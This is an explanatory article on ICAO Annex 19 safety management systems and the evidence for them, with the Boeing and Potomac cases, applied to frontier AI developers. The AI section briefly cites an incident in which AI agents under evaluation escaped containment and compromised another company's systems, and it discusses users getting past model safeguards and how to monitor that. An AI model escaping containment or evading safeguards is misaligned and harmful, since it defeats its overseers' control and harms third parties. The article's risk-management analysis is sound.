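# Aviation's Safety Management Systems (ICAO Annex 19) as a Model for Frontier AI Developers

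## What does Annex 19 require of aviation companies and governments?

Under Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, airlines, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and several other kinds of aviation business must run a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is the set of structures, accountabilities, policies and procedures with which an organisation manages safety. A company uses it to look for hazards before they cause an accident, decide which risks it can accept, check that its precautions work and encourage staff to report mistakes. The Convention is a treaty that governments signed in Chicago in 1944, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the Annex. Some proposals for governing frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, borrow parts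 of the SMS.

### How an ICAO standard binds

ICAO sets rules for governments, which turn them into national law and enforce them on airlines and other companies under their authority. ICAO has 193 member states, and a single flight may cross several of them, so the Convention calls on governments to keep their rules similar.

Each rule is either a Standard, which ICAO words with "shall", or a Recommended Practice, worded with "should". Governments undertake to conform to Standards, and under Article 38 of the Convention a government that cannot conform must notify ICAO of the difference. They only endeavour to follow Recommended Practices. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a letter from its secretary general to governments, describes Standards as having "a conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a government to the extent that the government has not notified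 a difference.

A government may notify ICAO that its own rule is weaker, or that it has no rule at all, and still comply with the Convention. Some governments do not send this notice on time, and ICAO has repeatedly complained about it. As a check, ICAO passes the differences it receives to the other governments, and since 1999 it has audited how well member states oversee safety.

Little in Annex 19 was new. Conferences of aviation authorities in 2006 and 2010 had recommended an Annex devoted to safety management, and ICAO's Council adopted one on 25 February 2013, applicable from 14 November that year. The foreword to the second edition, ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), traces the provisions to six older Annexes, on licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes. ICAO combined them so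 that governments would see these duties as one job. The second edition extended the Annex to makers of engines and propellers and turned its guidance on protecting safety reports into binding rules.

The version in force is the one that Amendment 2 produced, applicable since 26 November 2026. Governments must now require an SMS of:

- airlines and helicopter operators that fly international commercial services, and the approved maintenance organisations that serve them;
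- operators of remotely piloted aircraft (drones) that hold a certificate for international operations, and their approved maintenance organisations, both new with this amendment;
- designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers;
- air traffic services;
- certified aerodromes and, also new, certified heliports;
- approved training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of flight.

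Annex 19 calls these organisations service providers. Implementation will continue after the changes take effect. In its impact assessment, ICAO allows governments and companies one to two years for most of the changes and two to five years for those on measuring safety and analysing data.

### What a company must do

Appendix 2 of the Annex sets out the framework for a company's SMS, which has twelve elements grouped under four components. ICAO calls these minimum requirements and lets how elaborate a system the company builds on them vary with its size and complexity.

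The first component, safety policy, objectives and resources, has five elements. The first is management commitment, which the company sets out in a written policy. The policy commits the necessary resources and explains how staff should report. It must also name the kinds of behaviour the company will not accept and describe the circumstances in which it will not punish staff. A mechanic who notices his own mistake needs to know whether he will be punished before he reports it, and he could not know this if the company decided case by case. ICAO calls it "fundamental to safety reporting" that staff can trust they will not suffer for acts or omissions in keeping with their training and experience. The company derives safety objectives from the policy and later measures itself against them.

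The second element is accountability. The company must identify an accountable executive, who answers on its behalf for the SMS whatever other functions he or she has. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the guidance that accompanies the Annex, defines this executive as "a single, identifiable person". ICAO allows people to delegate responsibilities but not accountabilities, so an airline's accountable executive can hand the daily running of the system to a safety manager but must still answer for it if it fails. The third element requires the company to appoint this safety manager, who may do other work as long as it creates no conflict of interest.

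Under accountability, the company must also define which levels of management have authority to decide that a risk is tolerable. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), by ICAO's expert Safety Management Panel, gives some examples. A company might accept one medium risk for only a month or fifty flight hours, with extra precautions in the meantime, and another only after its safety review board has formally agreed. The panel writes that acceptability is "always a business, executive decision". The decision is partly financial, and ICAO warns in its manual that a company could go bankrupt if it spends too much on protection, or suffer a catastrophe if it spends too much on production.

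Under the component's last two elements, a company that must keep an emergency response plan has to coordinate it with those of the organisations it works with, and every company must keep an SMS manual and records of what the system does.

The second component is safety risk management, and its first element is hazard identification. A hazard is a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. People often confuse hazards with their consequences. In ICAO's example, a fifteen-knot wind helps an aircraft when it blows straight down the runway but is a hazard when it blows across. The consequence is the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. Companies must look for hazards both reactively and proactively. Reactively, they investigate accidents and incidents to find what contributed to them. Proactively, they collect data on lesser events and ordinary operations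 from flight recorders, staff reports and audits, and look for anything that could lead to an accident. Since Amendment 2, they must also look for hazards at their interfaces with other organisations. For example, staff from many organisations work around the same aircraft when it is refuelled, loaded and boarded between flights.

The component's other element requires the company to analyse, assess and control the risk from each hazard it finds. A safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences.

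Safety assurance, the third component, exists because precautions become less effective over time. ICAO draws on Scott Snook's theory of "practical drift", that any system's daily performance departs from its design as equipment behaves unexpectedly and people find workarounds to get the job done. So the company must measure its safety performance and its progress towards its objectives, and check that its risk controls work. It does this using safety performance indicators, which are data-based measures it tracks.

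Assurance also includes management of change. The company needs a process to identify changes that may affect the level of risk, and to identify and manage the risks those changes bring. In the manual, ICAO has companies do this before the change takes effect. The wording is broad enough to cover a new aircraft type, a new contractor or a round of redundancies. Under the component's last element, continual improvement, the company applies the same scrutiny to the SMS itself.

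The fourth component, safety promotion, consists of training and communication. Staff must be competent in their SMS duties, and the company must tell them why it takes safety actions and why it introduces or changes procedures. ICAO wants staff to know these reasons because it considers safety culture, in the words of its manual, "arguably the single most important influence on the management of safety". It expects a company that has every required element but a poor culture to underperform. The Annex itself provides no evidence on whether companies with an SMS have fewer accidents.

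### One hazard through the risk matrix

The usual tool for assessing a risk is a matrix with five levels of probability and five of severity. The version below comes from the manual's fourth edition. ICAO had planned a fifth for late 2025, but Belshaw (2026) told fellow air traffic controllers in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)* that publication had slipped to the first half of 2026. ICAO's guidance page still offered the fourth edition in June, as did its safety management page in early November.

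| Probability | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4: Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
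| 1: Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Intolerable" means the company must reduce the risk at once or stop the activity. "Tolerable" means it can continue the activity with its precautions in place, perhaps after a manager has formally accepted the risk. "Acceptable" means no further action is needed. The severity scale runs from multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft (A) down to few consequences (E). The probability scale is based on experience. An "occasional" event has occurred infrequently, a "remote" one has occurred rarely, and an "improbable" one is not known to have occurred.

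The Safety Management Panel works through a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. An airline parks its aircraft without knowing for how long, so it does not follow the manufacturer's instructions for long-term storage. The aircraft stay parked for more than six months, and the airline furloughs many of the people who track maintenance. When the airline wants to fly them again, the hazard is that nobody knows whether the aircraft are airworthy.

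In the panel's sample risk register, the risk starts with a probability of "occasional" and a severity of "major" (cell 4C). The first mitigation is to contact the manufacturer and complete a full inspection and repair programme, approved by the aviation authority, for bringing aircraft out of storage. This lowers the risk to "remote" and "minor" (3D), which is still only tolerable. The second is a test flight with trained pilots before any passengers board, which lowers the risk to "improbable" and "minor" (2D), in the acceptable region. The airline then tracks the number of defects in each aircraft system, with alert levels that prompt action, and if defects keep appearing, the risk was rated too low.

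The example also exposes a weakness, probably unintentionally. In the guide's text, the panel rates the same hazard 4B, which is one step more severe and counts as intolerable. The same experts thus gave one hazard both a rating that means "stop" and one that means "a manager may accept this". The panel warns that it chose the ratings for demonstration, without data. But it also lists such inconsistency among the matrix's known faults. Different people can give the same risk opposite ratings, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Inspectors have found companies that copied their matrix from another firm, or that worked backwards from the green cells and adjusted the definitions until no action was necessary. Some lowered a rating as soon as they had planned a precaution. The panel thinks a company that relies on training to reduce a risk should not lower the probability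 until everyone has had the training.

A precaution may also create a new danger. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The panel points to the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain.

The matrix can authorise little, as the case of the stored aircraft also shows. The law forbids an airline to operate an aircraft that it knows to be unairworthy, so a rating of 4C, though tolerable on the matrix, would not have let such an aircraft take off. An SMS adds to the ordinary rules on design, maintenance, crew training and other matters, and replaces none of them. In Amendment 2, ICAO opened the SMS chapter with a note that compliance with the regulations for obtaining a licence, certificate or approval "provides the foundation". The note is not binding, but governments must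 in any case make sure that a company meets the established requirements before it may operate.

### What a government must do

Governments manage aviation safety through a State safety programme (SSP), a set of laws, policies, processes and activities with the same four components as an SMS. A government must look for hazards across its whole aviation system, including those that no single company would see in its own data. It must also assess the risks and check whether its remedies work.

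The programme rests on eight "critical elements" of oversight, which are also what ICAO's auditors look for. A government must:

1. pass an aviation law, which has to give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records;
2. issue operating regulations;
3. set up authorities with adequate money and enough qualified people;
4. set qualifications for technical staff and train them;
5. supply them with guidance, tools and safety-critical information;
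6. license and certify people and organisations before they operate;
7. keep inspecting and auditing them afterwards;
8. resolve the safety issues it finds, by enforcement where necessary.

ICAO recommends that governments offer pay and conditions good enough to recruit and keep qualified inspectors. Since Amendment 2, governments must also use a proper method to work out how many inspectors they need.

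An airline must make its SMS acceptable to the state where it has its principal place of business, and an aircraft designer must do the same for the state with jurisdiction over it. The second edition of Annex 19 required this acceptance but only recommended that governments periodically review each company's safety performance. Since Amendment 2, governments must have mechanisms to assess each SMS periodically and to monitor safety performance. They must also set out when a company may deal with a safety issue internally, to the authority's satisfaction.

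Amendment 2 also removed governments' duty to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for their aviation systems, expressed in indicators and targets. Many governments found this hard, and ICAO replaced it with a more basic duty. Governments must choose indicators, add qualitative evidence as needed, set targets where appropriate, and use these to track progress towards their objectives. ICAO still defines safety as a state in which risks stay at "an acceptable level", but it no longer requires each government to declare what that level is. ICAO estimates that governments will need two to five years to meet even this simpler duty, partly because meaningful indicators need data that are not always available, even in an industry that has counted its accidents for decades.

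### Reports and their protection

Much of the data comes from people who report what they saw or did. Governments run mandatory reporting systems for incidents and must also set up a voluntary system to collect what the mandatory ones miss. Under Amendment 2, both feed a single national system for safety data. A voluntary system may be anonymous, in which case nobody can ask the reporter for more details, or confidential, in which case a designated custodian knows the reporter's name and keeps it from everyone else.

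Appendix 3 of the Annex requires governments to ensure that nobody uses the reports in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations such as airlines. Governments must also prevent anyone from disclosing the reports to the public or using them for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety. States with freedom-of-information laws must make an exception in them for voluntary reports. ICAO's reason is that if reports are used for other purposes, people stop making them, and safety suffers.

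The protection has three exceptions, and a competent authority designated under national law, which may be a court, must decide whether each applies. The authority may lift the protection if the facts reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity. It may also release a report if this is necessary for the proper administration of justice or for safety, but in these two cases it must find that the benefits outweigh the harm to future reporting, such as the reports other pilots might not file.

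Despite these protections, a government may always use a report to take preventive or corrective action, such as ordering a repair. Once investigators open a formal accident inquiry, their records come under the separate protections of Annex 13. The duty to protect applies only to voluntary reports. ICAO recommends, but does not require, that governments protect mandatory reports in the same way.

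## Has safety management made flying safer?

Commercial flying has become much safer over the past few decades, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from safety management systems. Too many other things improved at the same time, and most studies that try to measure the systems' effect come from other industries.

### The accident record

ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million scheduled airline flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, down from ten in 2024, and the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million. Deaths still rose, from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts accidents differently. It recorded 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, slightly above its five-year average of 1.27, and its count of fatal accidents rose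 from seven to eight (IATA, 2026).

Annual counts of fatal accidents are so small that they vary a lot by chance. If flying had been as risky in 2024 as in 2025, fourteen fatal accidents would still split between the two years at least as unevenly as ten and four almost one time in five. The rate for all accidents also fluctuates. It rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), but airlines probably did not become a third worse at managing safety in a year.

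The long decline in accidents started too early for SMS to explain all of it. Accidents among US commercial operators had been falling for decades, according to *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US airlines have had to run an SMS only since 2018, according to FLYING's *FAA Issues Final SMS Rule*. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, cockpits gained warnings of terrain and nearby aircraft, pilots trained in better simulators, and air traffic control improved. Most large aviation countries also adopted SMS within some years of each other, so there are few airlines without one for comparison.

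### Studies of SMS effectiveness

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), searched seven databases for peer-reviewed articles that measured the effect of an SMS, or part of one, on safety. Of the 2,009 articles it found, 37 qualified, and three of those concerned aviation. Only 14 of the 37 covered systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, which is the main purpose of an airline's SMS, and the other 23 covered workplace injuries.

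Nineteen studies used objective measures, ranging from workers' unsafe acts to injuries and industrial accidents. The other 18 relied on questionnaires, in which people typically rated both their company's safety management and its safety. People who like their employer may score both highly, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that safety management improves safety. The only randomised controlled trial among the 37 studies did not measure safety outcomes.

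The most favorable results for SMS came from two studies of manufacturing and chemical companies, which found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems, but careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. The evidence was weaker for catastrophes. In one European study, audit scores for safety management predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. A US study found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents, so a company cannot assume that a good injury record protects it from disaster.

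Thomas still concluded that well-implemented systems are associated with better safety. He noted that parachutes, like SMS, have never been tested in a randomised trial. This is a fair defence of accident investigation, since a company has to know the cause of an accident to prevent a repeat, but it is a weaker defence of a package of twelve elements. Thomas found no agreement on which parts of an SMS matter most, and he warned that each new part may take time from the ones that matter. Darby (2013) discussed the review in *SMS Under the Microscope*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, and asked whether SMS had been "oversold".

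Later work has done little to settle the matter. The International Transport Forum reports that many experts credit SMS with improving how organisations manage safety, but that a lack of statistics makes the effect hard to show. A more recent systematic review, summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2025), is about healthcare.

The FAA had no better evidence when it extended the SMS requirement in 2024. It estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year and described the benefits without quantifying them. Its analysts looked at 248 accidents that charter and air tour operators had between 2015 and 2019, and judged that an SMS could have mitigated 39 of them. Such judgements benefit from hindsight, because an analyst who knows how an accident happened can easily see which hazard the company should have found.

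The FAA also cited what it called "anecdotal evidence" from companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily. One reported that its managers now took formal action on high-risk issues within hours, and another that the major risks it tracked had dropped substantially. Neither report includes accident counts or a comparison group.

### Boeing's voluntary SMS

Aviation's closest equivalent to a frontier AI developer is an aircraft manufacturer, because it designs a complex product that other companies operate. US manufacturers came late to SMS. Congress ordered the FAA in 2020 to require it of them, and the resulting rule took effect on 28 May 2024. It covers companies that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller, and those that license a design to or from another company. They had to submit a plan for FAA approval by 28 November 2024, according to CustomsMobile's *Requirements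 for production certificate holders*, and must have a working SMS by 28 May 2027, a deadline that Business Aviation Insider's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026) also gave in January. Companies that make only parts are outside the rule but may join a voluntary programme, which the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024) describes.

Few manufacturers had volunteered before the rule. In October 2023 the FAA's voluntary programme for manufacturers had 30 participants, and the FAA had accepted the SMSs of five of them.

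Boeing ran an SMS voluntarily. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, lists minor injuries to one flight attendant and seven passengers.

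The bolts that should have held the plug were missing because workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had failed to put them back in September 2023, as ConsumerAffairs reports in *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*. Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close these plugs, but none of them was working when colleagues closed this one. Nobody documented the job properly, so no inspector checked it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

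Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in 2020 published its review of Boeing's safety culture and SMS, and of the FAA's practice of letting company employees do some certification work. The panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents. It conducted more than 250 interviews and read more than 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

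On paper, Boeing had what an SMS needs: a manual, employee procedures and safety messages from management. But it kept revising the manual, and the panel doubted that the messages reached the whole workforce. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that constant changes to training and procedures confused employees. He also reported that there was a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and that the people who check Boeing's aircraft were unsure whether they could raise problems without retaliation. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee called for safety management systems "not in name – but in reality" at both Boeing and the FAA.

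These findings partly explain why the SMS did not help in Renton. The hazard there was that people could work on an aircraft without leaving a record. A mechanic might have reported this, or an audit might have found it by comparing finished aircraft with their paperwork. Both depend on factory workers who know and trust the system. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB later recommended a review of Boeing's safety culture to help integrate its SMS with its wider quality system, which suggests the two were not yet working as one. The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

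### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed near the approach to runway 33, where the jet was about to land.

Data from before the collision already showed the danger. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Some encounters may have been harmless, since the count does not show whether a pilot could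 see the other aircraft and was keeping clear. Radar data also showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights over 13 months exceeded the altitude limit at least once on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened.

However, one common indicator, taken alone, would have given little reason to look at Washington. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It issued such orders near the airport 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

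The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had a well-documented SMS and access to most of the data. But it used its radar records mainly to study efficiency and did not routinely count close encounters. Another of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none as a near midair collision.

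PSA had an SMS, as the law required, but could not see the FAA's data on close encounters. The Army was only beginning to introduce its own version of an SMS. It did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, and pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions until shortly before the collision, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

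The tower's controllers saw the danger and, after a near miss in 2013, formed a working group that proposed moving or abolishing this part of Route 4. Higher management did not adopt the proposal, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for places on the ground.

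In 2023 the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they assigned one controller to both helicopters and airliners. The NTSB thinks this made supervisors less likely to weigh the risk. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were present to split them. An SMS includes management of change, which is meant for decisions like dropping this rule.

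The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to act on warnings first among the causes. The contributing factors include the Army's incomplete SMS and the FAA's failure to follow and fully integrate its own. The report also contains a small piece of evidence that the basic idea of an SMS works. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners.

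### Paperwork or poor implementation?

Critics complain that companies can satisfy an SMS requirement with documents alone. Thomas says regulators based SMS rules on whatever looked like best practice, because companies were asking them to "just tell me what I have to do to be compliant". A company with this attitude may end up with a manual nobody uses. The US deadline could encourage that attitude, since about 1,848 charter operators must declare by May 2027 that they comply. Rodrigues (2026), in *Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, argues that the real test is whether their systems flourish in the years after the deadline.

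Defenders reply that the failures come from poor implementation. The NTSB seems to agree, because it asked for an audit of the FAA's SMS and a more robust SMS at the Army after the Washington collision. Similarly, a witness testifying on Canadian rail safety said that companies can look alike on paper, but how well the system works depends on how mature their safety culture is (openparliament.ca).

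Boeing and Washington both fit the reply that SMS was poorly implemented, but so would any accident. If people treat a crash as proof of poor implementation, no crash can count against SMS. Assessors therefore have to grade the implementation before the outcome is known and without seeing the company's accident record. They could check how long a reported hazard waits for a decision, how many reports lead to a change, and whether mechanics know how to file a report. If the defenders are right, companies with high grades should later have fewer serious incidents than companies with equally complete manuals but low grades. If the grades don't predict incidents, the critics have the better case.

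In its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, the ATSB has begun examining common deficiencies in airlines' systems. To judge whether these systems have made flying safer, researchers would also need to know how often the same deficiencies occur at airlines that have had no accidents.

The US deadline for charter operators to adopt safety management offers a better chance of measuring its effect. Charter operators had 215 accidents from 2015 to 2019. If they flew about as much in a later five-year period, a 30% fall in accidents would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a 10% fall would not. Researchers could compare operators that adopt safety management because of the deadline with the 45 that were in the FAA's voluntary programme by October 2023, allowing for the likelihood that the volunteers were already more careful.

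Even if good implementation prevents accidents, a legal requirement may achieve little. Governments can make a company write a manual and appoint a safety manager, but they cannot easily make its managers listen to safety concerns. The FAA wrote the US rules on SMS but failed to follow its own system. If an SMS works only where the culture is already good, requiring one will mostly help the companies that need it least.

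There are too few large manufacturers, and too few crashes, to test any of this statistically for manufacturers. An inspector can still check a sample of finished aircraft for unrecorded work. If an SMS is in use on the factory floor, the company should find such cases before the inspector does.

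## What would an SMS look like inside a frontier AI developer?

Nobody appears to have proposed that frontier AI developers adopt all twelve elements of aviation's SMS. Researchers have borrowed parts of it, usually along with practices from banking and nuclear power, and developers have built some similar parts on their own.

### Proposals that borrow from aviation

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing a full system. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the owners but owns no risk, so the person responsible for giving warnings does not also have a deadline to meet. A board committee oversees senior management. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the process works, and outside auditors add technical expertise.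 The developer records every risk in a register, with its owner, its level before and after precautions, and a plan of action.

Much of this scheme comes from banks and listed companies. The part most clearly borrowed from aviation is "just culture", in which staff can report problems without retaliation. The chief risk officer resembles an airline's safety manager but ranks higher, and no role in the scheme quite matches aviation's accountable executive. The chief risk officer is accountable for the process and the owners for the decisions, so if a well-run process ends in a bad decision, each can blame the other.

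Campos and colleagues propose that developers track two kinds of measure to decide when to act. Key risk indicators measure danger, mostly by what a model can do, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. Developers set thresholds in pairs, so that when a model reaches a given level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, development stops until they do. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a set level of security against theft, which keeps the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. An airline would call both measures safety performance indicators, but it would also have years of data from ordinary flights, while most of the developer's figures would come from tests.

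*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) discusses Annex 19, though not as a template for developers. It draws on aviation's mix of fixed requirements and probability estimates. An aircraft designer must show that the aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is, while many other hazards are assessed with a risk matrix. For AI, the paper argues for fixed guarantees against the most severe harms, whose probability "must be zero", and probability estimates for the rest.

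Aviation does not go that far. The engine rule makes one failure survivable, but aircraft can still crash in other ways. US regulators also tolerate catastrophic failure conditions that occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a limit Campos and colleagues cite. As Touzet and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet give the kind of guarantee they want, because developers train models on data rather than design them part by part. They call for research into AI that can be proved safe.

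A developer could adopt a more modest fixed requirement today, such as not releasing a model until outside testers have finished their work. This would guarantee that the testing took place, though not that the model is safe.

Other proposals borrow less from aviation. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules for aviation software, nuclear energy, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose better safety documentation and accountability.

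### What developers already do

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve cover safeguards for released models, accountability and future updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. These figures reflect only written policies, and a company may do more or less in practice.

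California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

Frontier AI developers do assign responsibility for safety, but not always to a single accountable executive, as aviation does. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk standards. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together with the chief executive whether certain measures were sufficient. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group and Google an AGI Safety Council. A committee is a poor substitute for an accountable executive, because each member can assume that someone else is responsible. Most of the five frameworks also did not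 say clearly whether the people in charge would get enough staff and money.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about organisation. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for risk into four jobs, much as Campos and colleagues do: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing independent assurance. They must give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also promote a healthy risk culture, as shown, for example, by anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and by reporting channels that people use.

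None of these papers compares the frameworks with the components of an SMS. The ratings in the table are therefore a judgement based on published documents, and cover the elements that are easiest to compare.

| SMS requirement | What developers have | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | Published frameworks at twelve companies | Exists |
| Safety objectives | Dated public goals at Anthropic | Partial |
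| One accountable executive | Named officers or committees, sometimes with shared decisions | Partial |
| Rules on who may accept which risk | Senior approval for the most dangerous models, little on lesser risks | Partial |
| Protection for staff who report | Channels for reporting breaches of the framework | Partial |
| Hazard identification | Tests for a list of dangerous capabilities | Partial |
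| Risk assessment | Capability thresholds, rarely tied to probability and severity | Partial |
| Risk controls | Safeguards on use, and security against theft | Exists |
| Management of change | Tests of new models, little on new teams, tools or procedures | Partial |
| Continual improvement | Updates to the policy, less on whether the system works | Partial |
| Safety training for all staff | Little in the frameworks | Mostly missing |

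Anthropic's objectives are a good example of what an SMS requires. In February 2026 the company set a goal to be able, by 1 January 2027, to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The company had set the deadline and the measure of success in advance, but it also judged the result itself.

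Reporting is further from the aviation model. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy. This helps employees who suspect that the company has broken its own rules. An airline's system is also meant for mechanics who want to report their own mistakes. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an engineer who left a safety filter off during an experiment and wants to report it before anyone notices.

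A developer can also change its framework more freely than an airline can its SMS. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it released a substantially different version, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centers on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for external review. The rewrite may be an improvement, but an airline that rewrote its SMS would have to keep it acceptable to the aviation authority.

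### Releasing a model as a managed change

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is much better at programming than its predecessor, and wants to sell access to it. Under an SMS, the release would go through management of change.

The developer would also go through the process for changes before release, first when it starts training a model and again before its own staff use it. An aircraft becomes dangerous to the public when it flies, but a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes a similar rule in law, with mandatory risk assessments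 each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Campos and colleagues would do most of the work before the main training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

The team first has to name the hazard, which is that the model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and that some users can get it to do so even though its developer trained it to refuse. "Cyberattacks" would be the wrong entry, because an attack is a consequence of the hazard. Another hazard arises where the developer's responsibility meets the customer's, since customers may connect the model to tools that the developer never tested.

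Based on this description, the developer can choose its controls. It can improve the model's training, filter requests and answers, check the identity of customers who want the strongest hacking abilities, and protect the model against theft. It should not count a filter it plans to install next month as a current control, just as an airline should not count training its staff have yet to receive.

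The company must also decide who may accept the remaining risk, and it should do so long before a release decision is due. A product manager might be allowed to approve a model that has crossed no capability threshold. If a model has crossed one, only the accountable executive could approve it, with written advice from the safety manager. The executive could also accept the risk temporarily, as airlines sometimes do, for example by limiting the release to a few hundred customers for thirty days. Nobody could approve a release if the safeguards miss their required level.

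One possible indicator, which Campos and colleagues suggest, is the number of interactions per month in which users get past the safeguards. The developer can only count those it detects, so a low number could mean strong safeguards or weak monitoring. To tell these apart, it could have its own testers try to get past the safeguards and record how many attempts the monitoring catches. Before release, the developer should choose an alert level and decide what it will do if the number reaches that level, such as restricting access to the model.

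ICAO's *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* describes continuous risk assessment as part of an SMS's purpose, so the process continues after release. The team would compare how people used the model with what the tests had predicted, first on a fixed date and then whenever something important changes. Better prompts, new tools and new software around a model can all make it more capable without further training, and each might need its own assessment. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the model, and the review can only improve the next release.

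The developer can write all of this down without estimating the risk. But the register also has a column for probability, which the executive needs to tell a tolerable risk from an intolerable one. An airline would start its estimate from its records, but the developer has no record of serious attacks with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

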